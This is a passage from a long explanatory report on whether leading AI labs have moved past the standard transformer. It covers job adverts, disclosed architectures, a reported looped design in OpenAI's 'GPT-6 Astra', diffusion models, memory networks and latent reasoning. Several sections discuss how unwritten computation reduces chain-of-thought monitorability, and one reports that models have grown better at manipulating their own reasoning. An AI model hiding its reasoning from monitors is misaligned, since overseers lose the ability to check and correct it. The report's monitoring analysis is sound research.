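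However, the advertisement's text was already online in 2024, and it lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as recent examples of the team's work. OpenAI was therefore making long-term bets about two years before it hired Shazeer. This is good evidence of a lasting programme, but not of a breakthrough in 2026. OpenAI also wants applicants who know the latest "transformer modifications for efficiency", so much of the team's daily work probably stays close to the current design.

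Anthropic also lists model architecture as a research area when advertising jobs on its pretraining team, alongside algorithms, data processing and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training). More unusually, Anthropic mentions an "Interpretability Architectures project" in a job advertisement for its interpretability group, which studies what happens inside a network. The project involves the pretraining team, and its name suggests networks designed to be easier to inspect. A lab might want such a network even if it performed slightly worse than a standard transformer, so the usual argument about which design scales best wouldn't settle whether a lab would build one. But the project could also consist of small additions to a transformer.

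A "new paradigm" can mean a new way of training rather than a new network. In an advertisement for a "context researcher", OpenAI writes that "the final enabler for AGI is spending compute on context", meaning the material a model has in front of it while it works, and offers a part in "the next paradigm of model training". This is related to the problem Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to work on, which is that a model forgets what it learned from its context once the conversation ends. But the job is on a team that trains agents after pretraining, and its methods could work on an ordinary transformer without changing any layers.

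### Undisclosed changes to the main models

OpenAI has had an architecture team responsible for "advancing the neural network architecture" of its flagship language models, according to *Research Engineer/Scientist, Long Context (Foundations)*, a job advertisement that has since closed. The work runs from basic science to the engineering needed to train and deploy models at scale. In another advertisement, OpenAI favours applicants whose contributions have already been used in major training runs. Presumably some of the team's ideas end up in OpenAI's products, and since the company doesn't publish the designs of those products, some of the changes are probably secret.

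It is harder to tell how large the changes are. OpenAI lists "long-context and efficient attention" among the relevant interests for the London version of the training job, but an engineer who had built either DeepSeek-V4, which is still a transformer, or Kimi K3, which is a hybrid, would suit the job.

The experience that labs ask for in job advertisements suggests the smaller kind of change. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* lists language modelling with "transformer architectures" as preferred experience, and OpenAI similarly wants people who know transformer modifications. A lab that had moved its main model to another network would probably look for people who had worked with that network, but it might leave this out of a public advertisement to keep the change secret. The wording is therefore only weak evidence against a hybrid. It is somewhat better evidence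 against a main model with no attention at all, because it would be odd to ask for transformer experience to work on such a model.

### A better system kept back

The reports about Shazeer describe work he will do at OpenAI, and none describes a system the company already has. He joined in June and had been there less than six months by early December. If he finds a successor to the transformer, his appointment will look like the start of it, but he can't be the reason for any better system OpenAI had before he joined.

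Of these executives, Altman has come closest to making the strongest claim. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find" and that it will bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. Altman added that he would look for such a breakthrough with AI's help. gentic.news' *Sam Altman Teases 'Massive Upgrade' AI Architecture*, an AI-generated article dated March 15, 2026, presented this as an announcement that a new architecture was coming. But people don't usually bet on the existence of something they already have, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, points out that Altman did not claim to have found it.

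Marcus goes too far in the other direction by treating the remark as a concession that AI needs a new architecture to reach human-level intelligence. Altman said he expects a large gain, and he could expect that while believing that the present approach will reach human-level intelligence more slowly. At Stanford he told an audience that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. The two statements are compatible because a large language model doesn't have to be a transformer.

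Shazeer's appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI has a hidden system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone had put the chance of such a system at 5% and thought the appointment 1.5 times as likely if it existed. The odds would go from 5:95 to 7.5:95, raising the probability to about 7%. The probability would reach 50% only if the appointment were 19 times as likely with a hidden system as without one. That is hard to believe, since Altman says he had wanted Shazeer for a decade and Google had paid billions to get him back.

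To know that another design beat its main models, a lab would probably have had to train it at close to full size. Huxiu, drawing partly on a podcast interview with Shazeer, explains that an improvement found in a small model may disappear in a large one, and that several tricks that each work alone may not work together. At the largest scale, a lab gets one run, and its experts try to work out which parts helped. At the chip prices used earlier, a run 70 times the size of GPT-4's would cost about $2 billion. A large lab could afford that, but many employees would have to know about it.

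Insiders' actions and writing are slight evidence against the claim. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 to look for an architecture that learns from experience, which would have been strange if he knew OpenAI already had one, though he may not have known about every project. Jakub Pachocki wrote in November that modern AI mostly comes from training a predictor. That description doesn't specify the type of network, but he would be less likely to give it if his company's best system had a different training goal.

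### The disclosure that would settle it

A lab could confirm the strongest claim by publishing the hidden system's design and training goal, along with its scores and those of the main model the lab was selling at the time. The lab would have to run both systems on the same tests and allow them the same amount of computation for answering. To show that the design explained the better scores, it would also have to report how much computation it used to train each system, since one trained with ten times as much might score higher whatever its design. Publishing the parameters would let outsiders check the architecture.

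Refuting the claim is harder, because a lab's internal models may differ from the ones it sells. The lab would have to let an outside inspector examine the layer types and pretraining objective of every internal model that outscores its best product, including unfinished ones. The inspector could keep the details secret and publish only whether any of these models departs from attention or next-token prediction, and in which way. If none did, the strongest claim would be false for that lab on that date, but every other lab would need its own inspection.

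## What closed labs have disclosed about their main models

Without an inspection of that kind, the best evidence is what the companies have written about their own models. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the number of layers, their width and the attention pattern. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it described a "Transformer-style" model trained to predict the next token, but withheld the size and all other design details, citing competition and safety. It disclosed even less about GPT-5.6 in 2026. The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed, and calls this OpenAI's usual practice.

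Microsoft has disclosed that its closed model MAI-Thinking-1, the first reasoning model it built from scratch, is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. It also disclosed that the model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. But Microsoft compares the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, according to The Batch. A lab that is catching up risks less by describing its design than a lab in the lead does.

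### What OpenAI's open weights contain

OpenAI's most informative disclosure is a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as autoregressive mixture-of-experts transformers that build on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, 114.7 billion of them in the feed-forward experts. Each layer has 128 experts. For each token, the router picks the four with the highest scores and weights their outputs by a softmax over those scores. A token therefore uses one in 32 of the expert parameters, or about 3.6 billion. Adding 0.96 billion for attention and about 0.58 billion for the output layer gives 5.1 billion, the active total that OpenAI reports. The model needs enough memory for all 117 billion parameters but does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 5-billion-parameter network.

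Each attention layer has 64 query heads that share 8 key–value heads of dimension 64. Half the layers use full attention. The other half, alternating with them, use local attention, in which a token can draw only on the most recent 128 tokens. OpenAI traces this alternation to GPT-3. The cache formula given earlier shows what the two measures save at the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, assuming 2 bytes per number:

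| Design | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| 64 key–value heads, full attention in all 36 layers | 77 GB |
| 8 key–value heads, full attention in all 36 layers | 9.7 GB |
| 8 key–value heads, full attention in 18 layers (gpt-oss-120b) | 4.8 GB |

The 18 local layers add less than 5 MB between them, because they never need to store more than 128 tokens each.

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, since the dot product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens stand. The gpt-oss models use rotary positions to fix this. The network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n*, the score from one pair becomes

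$$q^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k$$

where *R* is a rotation and *θ* is the angle per token. Only the distance between the tokens remains in the formula. If *θ* is 30 degrees and both arrows start out as (1, 0), a key two tokens back gets a score of cos 60° = 0.5, whether the tokens are the third and fifth or the 1,003rd and 1,005th. A head of dimension 64 has 32 such pairs, each turning at its own speed, so some register short distances and others long ones.

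OpenAI also changed the softmax. Ordinary attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. In gpt-oss each head has a learned number *b*, and the softmax adds exp(*b*) to its denominator. In the "the cat sat" example, the exponentials were 1, 7.39 and 2.72. With *b* = 2, the denominator rises from 11.11 to 18.5 and the weights fall to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. A large enough *b* brings the weights close to zero, so the head takes almost nothing from the text.

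### How much gpt-oss reveals about the models OpenAI sells

The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3. The larger gpt-oss model comes close to o4-mini on standard tests. The architecture section of the gpt-oss model card cites earlier published work for nearly every component. So in mid-2025 OpenAI could come close to the performance of one of its commercial reasoning models with a network made of publicly known parts. That makes it less likely that its products of the time depended on an exotic architecture, though their training methods and data could still have been special.

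The release is weaker evidence about the flagships, because choices that suit a cheap, compact model may not suit a large one. OpenAI stored the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter so that the larger gpt-oss model would fit on a single 80 GB chip, a limit that doesn't apply to a model running in its own data centres. The gpt-oss models handle only text, while GPT-5.6 also accepts images. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, compared with around $28 million for a run the size of GPT-4's.

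OpenAI also had a reason to leave valuable design ideas out of gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads a model can copy its design. OpenAI's release has no recurrent layers, which is good evidence that the company didn't need them at that size but weak evidence about the closed models it was training.

### The reported loop in GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information's news story *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* gave outsiders their first specific claim about the model's design. The story concerned a technique known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI used the technique for part of the model.

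A looped transformer passes each token's vector through the same group of layers several times before producing the next token, whereas an ordinary transformer passes it through each layer once. Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token gets 44 layers of processing, but the model stores parameters for only 22. It still needs a key-value cache for all 44, because the vectors entering a layer differ on the second pass and so produce different keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, and the model got worse. They also found that a third pass helped too little to justify the extra computation.

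Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping can't produce such savings in general because, as Raschka points out, running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 separate layers once. The saving is in memory for parameters. Arithmetic can fall if some tokens take fewer passes, as in Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a small router sets the number of passes for each token. In that paper's tests, the ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped design matched it at larger sizes and often did better. In this case, a small experiment would have led a lab to reject a design that improved with scale.

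OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the loop in its own documents. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company filters data and uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, but doesn't name an architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces a post in which Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means roughly the number of sequential steps the network needs to produce a token.

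The statement is compatible with many designs. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's figure is a multiple of an unknown number. If GPT-4 had, for example, 100 layers, Astra's depth could be anything from 50 to 200, and a depth of 200 could mean 50 layers run four times, 100 run twice or 200 run once. Raschka makes the same point and notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the loop, though he thinks it highly likely. Kahn's account comes closer to confirmation, since he reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

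It also doesn't determine what the design could do later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, objected that Astra might have a "dial" set to a low depth that OpenAI could easily turn up. This is possible in principle. Huginn, an academic looped model, can make use of 64 passes when answering, though it rarely ran that many in training. But Nanbeige's experience suggests that extra passes soon stop being worth the money, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these models Astra resembles.

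Users can't easily detect a loop from Astra's behaviour either. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, as one might expect if more of the thinking happened inside a loop. But *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives other reasons for the trend: models now reason while dealing with people, tools and other AIs, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them smarter even when they write no reasoning at all. A deeper network and a better-pretrained one would look much the same from outside. The essay doesn't describe Astra's network, and Pachocki calls the new algorithms of recent years largely "discoveries along the path of scaling".

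If the reports are right, Astra has a changed component in the sense used earlier. A looped transformer still consists of attention and feed-forward layers, still predicts tokens, and passes nothing from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary transformer does. It still writes out a chain of thought, but the loop adds unwritten computation between written tokens. That added computation could matter more to people who monitor the chain of thought than a switch to a hybrid would, even though looping departs less from the 2017 design.

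OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU law, states that the company did not make the model by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one. OpenAI therefore trained a new base model and was free to change any layer, so we can't assume that what is known about GPT-4 or gpt-oss applies to Astra. Pachocki's post also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

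### Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic

Google has disclosed more than OpenAI about the general type of network it uses. It describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers in its 2025 technical report, and Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts "transformer-based" model in the model card. "Sparse" means that only some experts run for each token. Google doesn't give the number of parameters, the number of experts or the kind of attention, and the kind of attention is where one would look for signs of a hybrid. Neither document covers Gemini 4.

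Such details are available for Gemma, Google's family of much smaller open-weight models. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Each layer sends a token to eight of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Of the 30 layers, 25 use local attention and five use full attention. ApX, a site that compiles model specifications, gives the local window as 1,024 tokens. With that window and a context of 131,072 tokens, the layers together store entries for 17% as many tokens as they would if they all used full attention, compared with about 50% in gpt-oss. Google restricts attention more than OpenAI does, but it hasn't replaced any of it with a recurrent memory.

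ApX also describes Gemma 4 as built from Gemini 3 research and technology. That could mean the two share a layer design, or only data and training methods. Local attention would save Google money in Gemini too, but Google advertises how well Gemini handles long documents, so it might keep more full-attention layers there than in Gemma, which is meant to run on one chip.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published the parameters of two of its flagships. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 314 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. It released Grok 2.5, also a mixture-of-experts transformer, in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4. These releases are better evidence than gpt-oss in one respect, because xAI built the models as products and not for release. But xAI released Grok 2.5 only after newer models had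 replaced it. A lab that changed its architecture between generations could follow the same policy and keep the new design private for a year or more.

Meta used to publish its best models at launch. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Meta moved to a closed line with Muse Spark. It announced version 1.3 in September 2026 and, according to The Information's summary, claimed stronger coding and 25% fewer tokens than the previous version. Using fewer tokens makes an answer cheaper with any network, so this claim is not evidence about the design.

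For Anthropic, the most useful evidence is a by-product of its interpretability research, which has to describe some parts of a network to study its internals. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) decomposes the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet halfway through its layers, in the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention and feed-forward layer adds its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute and keeps the original model's attention patterns. This method needs a network with both kinds of layer, so Claude 3.5 Haiku is clearly a transformer in the broad sense. The research does not show how many layers it has, whether it uses experts, or whether its attention is full or local. Both models are several generations older than Claude Fable 5.2.

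| Company | Model | What the company has disclosed | What it has withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Complete architecture and parameters | Training data |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Depth within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Size, types of layer, any looping |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Sparse mixture of experts, transformer-based | Size, number of experts, type of attention |
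| xAI | Grok 2.5 (released 2025) | Complete architecture and parameters | Training data |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Complete architecture and parameters | Full training data |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku (studied 2025) | Attention and feed-forward layers around a residual stream | Size, number of layers, type of attention |

### Which departures the documents exclude

None of these documents rules out modified transformer components, and gpt-oss has several. They do show that gpt-oss, Gemini 2.5 and 3, the released Grok and Llama models, and the two Claude models in the interpretability papers use attention. The evidence that Astra does is weaker because it comes from press reports. If part of Astra is a looped transformer, that part has attention, but the reports don't describe the rest.

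Hybrids are much harder to exclude. Open weights rule them out for gpt-oss, Grok 2.5 and Llama 4. Google's description of Gemini as "transformer-based" doesn't rule them out, because the term could fairly describe a hybrid like Kimi K3, which keeps full attention in a minority of its layers. Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't rule them out either, because a linear-attention layer can add about as much depth as a full-attention layer.

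OpenAI has stated that GPT-4 was trained to predict the next token and that gpt-oss is autoregressive. Google presented Gemini Diffusion as a separate experimental model, which suggests that the main Gemini models don't use diffusion. Astra's system card describes a long chain of thought and reinforcement learning, but both would be possible with a pretraining goal other than next-token prediction. The public documents therefore describe the models of 2024 and 2025 fairly clearly, but give little information about the flagships on sale in late 2026.

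### Who has a right to know

Regulators may know more than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the key design choices, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that build the model into their own products are also entitled to a description of the architecture, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so "a mixture-of-experts transformer" might be enough. The summary that developers must publish covers only training content. A European official could therefore find out whether Astra has a loop, which OpenAI's public summary wouldn't reveal.

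California's SB 53 requires less on this point, because it doesn't list architecture among the items developers must disclose. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report with items such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Companies may redact trade secrets.

A week after the Astra story, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a voluntary arrangement that would reveal more without exposing a whole design. Companies would regularly publish the approximate "opaque serial depth" of their models, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything down. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of inspecting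 the network. The reports would also cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood also suggests giving each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, so that outsiders could calculate the actual depth from a ratio like Pachocki's. Such reports would show whether a lab had started to rely on deep loops, but a hybrid of ordinary depth could still go unnoticed unless the company also disclosed its layer types.

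## Published research by large labs beyond the standard transformer

Large companies describe their research models in much more detail than the products they sell. In recent years Google and Meta have published work on language models that generate many tokens at once, networks that change some of their own parameters while running, models that predict video, and models that reason without writing out their steps. Nearly all of these systems still contain some transformer layers, and few have come close to being used in a flagship product.

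### Diffusion language models

Fortune (2025) reported that Google showed Gemini Diffusion at its developer conference in May 2025 as an experimental model with a waiting list. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a co-head of the Gemini project, said he had long dreamed of removing the need for left-to-right generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* gives the model's speed as 1,479 tokens per second after 0.84 seconds of overhead, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 1.5 seconds.

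Google compared Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models at the time. The two scored similarly on most coding tests, including LiveCodeBench, where Gemini Diffusion got 30.9% and Flash-Lite got 28.5%. Gemini Diffusion did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 40.4% to Flash-Lite's 56.5%. In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) recalls measuring the preview at 857 tokens per second and then hearing nothing more about it for a year, until Google released an open-weight successor, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026.

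The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that Google built the successor by further training the finished mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 on a new task. The training software takes a block of 256 tokens from a text, draws a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, and replaces each token, with probability *t*, by a random token from the vocabulary. The network receives the altered block and learns to output the original. Its loss is still −log *p* for each correct token, but the prediction at each position can now use the whole block and the text before it.

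To generate text, the model starts with a block of 256 random tokens. In each pass, it computes a probability distribution for every position. The software then accepts positions in order of entropy, lowest first, until their entropies add up to more than 0.1. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. The software fills the remaining positions with new random tokens and runs the network again. It stops when entropy is close to zero across the whole block and the most likely tokens have not changed since the previous pass. This takes about 12 passes on average, with a limit of 48.

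The entropy rule prevents clashes like the one between "New" and "City" in the earlier example of four city names. If the four names are equally likely, "New" as the first word and "City" as the second each have probability one half, and each position has an entropy of about 1.04. Accepting either word exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the software keeps only one. Once "New" is in place, the next pass can rule out "City".

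Seeing the whole block can help a model revise an answer that comes before its reasoning. Asked to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer first, Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but changed it to the correct answer, −25, as the reasoning formed later in the same block, taking five passes in all.

DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4 because it does more computation each time it reads its parameters from memory. A pass over 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long as Gemma 4 takes to produce one token, but yields about 20 finished tokens. Each pass takes 13.56 milliseconds, so DiffusionGemma generates about 1,460 tokens per second on one H100. Gemma 4 generates 204, or 303 when a small helper model drafts tokens for it to check.

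Speed costs accuracy on hard questions. The same DiffusionGemma weights can also write one token at a time, which helps separate the effect of the extra training from that of writing in parallel:

| Test (score, %) | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
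| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |

DiffusionGemma loses 19 points on AIME, 15 of them only when it writes in parallel. In coding, most of the loss remains when it writes one token at a time, so the extra training caused more of the loss there. DiffusionGemma also reasons more briefly, averaging about 4,000 tokens per answer against Gemma 4's 7,200, which probably explains part of the gap.

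These scores are a weak guide to what diffusion could do at its best. Google's team says it converted an existing model instead of pretraining one for diffusion, kept the conversion short, and tuned for speed. The team also compared Gemma 4 with Mercury 2, a closed diffusion model of unknown size from the start-up Inception Labs. Mercury 2 scored higher on AIME, with 91.7% at about 600 tokens per second, but trailed Gemma 4 by seven points on GPQA Diamond.

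Large cloud services have less to gain from diffusion. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions about 12 times, plus one more pass to store the result, so it does roughly 13 times as much arithmetic per token as a model that processes each token once. A chip serving a single user has spare capacity for this arithmetic, but it has less when many users share each reading of the parameters. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 pulled ahead in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, warn that diffusion can cost more in high-volume serving and recommend the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most. Google's diffusion work has so far gone from a demonstration to an experimental open model, but it has not replaced the main Gemini line.

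DiffusionGemma is also closer to a standard transformer language model than its name suggests. It keeps Gemma 4's transformer layers. Once a block is finished, the software freezes it, adds it to the key–value cache and starts the next one, so a 2,000-token answer is written as eight blocks in order. A user who saw only finished blocks would see the text arrive from left to right, one block at a time.

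### Memory that changes while the model runs

Diffusion leaves a model's parameters fixed once training ends. Google researchers have also worked on networks that keep adjusting some of their parameters as they read. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a second, smaller network to serve as its long-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v*, as attention does. But it doesn't store them. It trains the small network *M* to return *v* when given *k*, using the error

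$$\ell = \lVert M(k) - v \rVert^2$$

The gradient of this error, which gives the direction and size of the change needed in the memory's parameters, serves as the measure of surprise. A token that the memory already predicts well produces a small gradient and changes little. The full update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

where *θ* sets how strongly the present token counts, *η* carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, and *α* sets how much the memory forgets. The carry-over is there because what follows a surprising event may be worth remembering even if it is not surprising in itself. The model learns during ordinary training how to set all three for each token.

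As an example with invented numbers, suppose the memory is a single parameter *m* that starts at zero and returns *m*·*k* for a key *k*. If a token has key 2 and value 6, the squared error is 36 and the gradient is −24. With *θ* at 0.1 and no carry-over or forgetting, *m* rises to 2.4, and the memory returns 4.8 for that key. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −4.8 and *m* rises by 0.48.

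The model reads from the memory by passing a query through the small network without changing the network's weights. The main versions of Titans combine this memory with attention over a limited stretch of recent text, which makes them hybrids. Another version has no attention.

The largest models in the Titans paper had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. The two best Titans versions averaged 52.5% on a set of mostly common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, scored 51.4%, so a simpler design already achieved most of the gain over the transformer. Titans had a much larger advantage in a test of finding one fact in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. In the version where the other models scored lowest, Titans scored 95.2% and the state-space model Mamba-2 scored zero. However,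 that test compared only recurrent designs, and a transformer with full attention would have been a stronger baseline.

Outsiders had trouble checking the work because Google published no code. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri built their own small version for *Titans Revisited* (2025). The memory consistently helped, but the whole system still did worse than an older transformer at recommending films, mainly because it had to cut its input into short pieces. They then trained only the memory on new articles, keeping everything else frozen. After 50 rounds, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training lowered it slightly. The model was tiny, and the frozen part may not have suited a changing memory, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that updates its memory is learning a skill.

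Google's follow-up paper, *ATLAS* (2025), draws a similar distinction. Its method updates the memory from a window of tokens instead of just the latest one. The paper prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because the model typically keeps nothing it has learned once the memory is cleared. Titans therefore doesn't solve the problem that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to work on.

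*Nested Learning* (2025) is a more direct attempt. In a normal transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the feed-forward layers stay fixed after training. The paper treats these as two extremes and adds memories that update at rates in between, each with its own learning problem. Its design, Hope, combines a chain of these memories with a version of Titans that modifies its own update rule. A fast memory might change every few dozen tokens and a slow one every few million, so a passing detail would be less likely to overwrite an old skill. The paper reports gains in continual learning and long-context reasoning, but argues that forgetting follows naturally from compressing experience into a network of limited size. According to *The Post-Transformer Era*, the tested models had up to about 1.3 billion parameters, and it is still an unsolved problem how such a model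 should select what to keep for the long term.

*Titans + MIRAS*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, still presented this approach in December 2025 as a way to make models faster on very long texts. Google has not announced a Gemini model that uses it. Of the four lines of research, this one's layers differ most from the transformer's, and its published tests are among the smallest.

### World models

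Google DeepMind's Genie world models produce their predictions as video that a user can steer. The first Genie, which Jake Bruce and colleagues described in early 2024, had 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of footage of two-dimensional platform games. The footage didn't record which buttons the players had pressed, so one part of the system learned to sort the changes between successive frames into eight possible actions. Another part turned frames into tokens, and a third predicted the next frame's tokens from the earlier frames and the chosen action. All three parts used transformer layers.

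Genie 2 followed in December 2024 and generated three-dimensional scenes. It compressed each frame into a shorter list of numbers, then used a large transformer, with the same kind of mask as a language model, to predict the next frame's list by diffusion. Genie 3, from August 2025, generated scenes from a written description at 24 frames per second and kept them consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind announced it without a paper on its architecture. In January 2026, Google let some paying subscribers in the United States try it in an experimental tool, in sessions of up to 60 seconds.

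Genie has therefore got further towards customers than Titans has, but as a separate product, so it is no evidence that Gemini's network has changed. It also isn't much evidence of a move away from transformers, since the versions that DeepMind has described are built from them. Genie differs from standard language models in its data and training goal.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, applies the JEPA method to video. During training, the software hides parts of a clip and the model predicts an encoder's summary of them. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, and the largest encoder had about a billion parameters. The encoder and the predictor are both transformers.

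The main experiment tested whether this knowledge could guide a robot. Meta trained a second predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, this time including data on the arms' movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the results of many possible sequences of movements and chose the one whose predicted summary was closest to that of the goal. It made the first movement in that sequence, then planned again. In laboratories not included in its training data, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Planning took about 16 seconds per movement, compared with four minutes for a system based on Nvidia's video-generating Cosmos model.

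That is useful for research but too slow for most working robots. Meta released the parameters and has since published version 2.1, so the research has continued after its main advocate, Yann LeCun, left. The research is still separate from the language models that Meta sells.

### Reasoning without written steps

When a language model reasons in writing, each step ends in the choice of one token. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each choice can carry at most 15.6 bits of information. Its smallest version makes that choice from a vector of 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that may be redundant, but the difference may explain why researchers wanted to pass the vector directly to the next step.

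In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, published Coconut, a method that lets a language model do some of its reasoning without writing it out. For a set number of steps, the model uses the network's final vector directly as the next input instead of converting it into a token. It then returns to ordinary text to give its answer. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with a few of these internal steps, then the first two, and so on.

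Coconut's results were mixed. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with many dead ends, accuracy rose from 77.5% with written reasoning to 97.0%, and the model used about 14 steps instead of 49. An internal vector could apparently represent several paths at once, whereas a written step commits to one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%. Coconut also can't train on a whole text in one pass, as a standard transformer can, because each internal step depends on the result of the one before. Meta has announced no product that uses the method.

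Looped models avoid some of this difficulty by putting the extra steps inside the processing of a single token. In 2018 Google researchers, including the transformer co-author Lukasz Kaiser, published the Universal Transformer, which applied the same layer repeatedly. Interest returned in 2025. Huginn, the academic model that can use 64 passes when answering, had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Later that year ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published Ouro, a family of looped models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. ByteDance trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, which by a rough count took about as much computation as training GPT-3. It reported that they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests.

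If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, looping is the only one of these four lines of research to have reached a leading company's flagship model. The best-known papers on looped models came from Google, universities and ByteDance, not OpenAI, so a reader of OpenAI's publications would probably not have expected it to use looping.

Diffusion raises a similar concern about hidden reasoning, because DiffusionGemma carries numbers as well as tokens from one pass to the next. At each position, it averages the vectors of the tokens it is considering, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result into the next pass. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times Gemma 4's if only the finished text counts as interpretable, and 1.1 times if the intermediate states count too. They found the two models similarly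 easy to monitor. Many unwritten steps are therefore less worrying when researchers can read the intermediate states, which is much easier if those states stay close to actual words.

### The effort behind the papers

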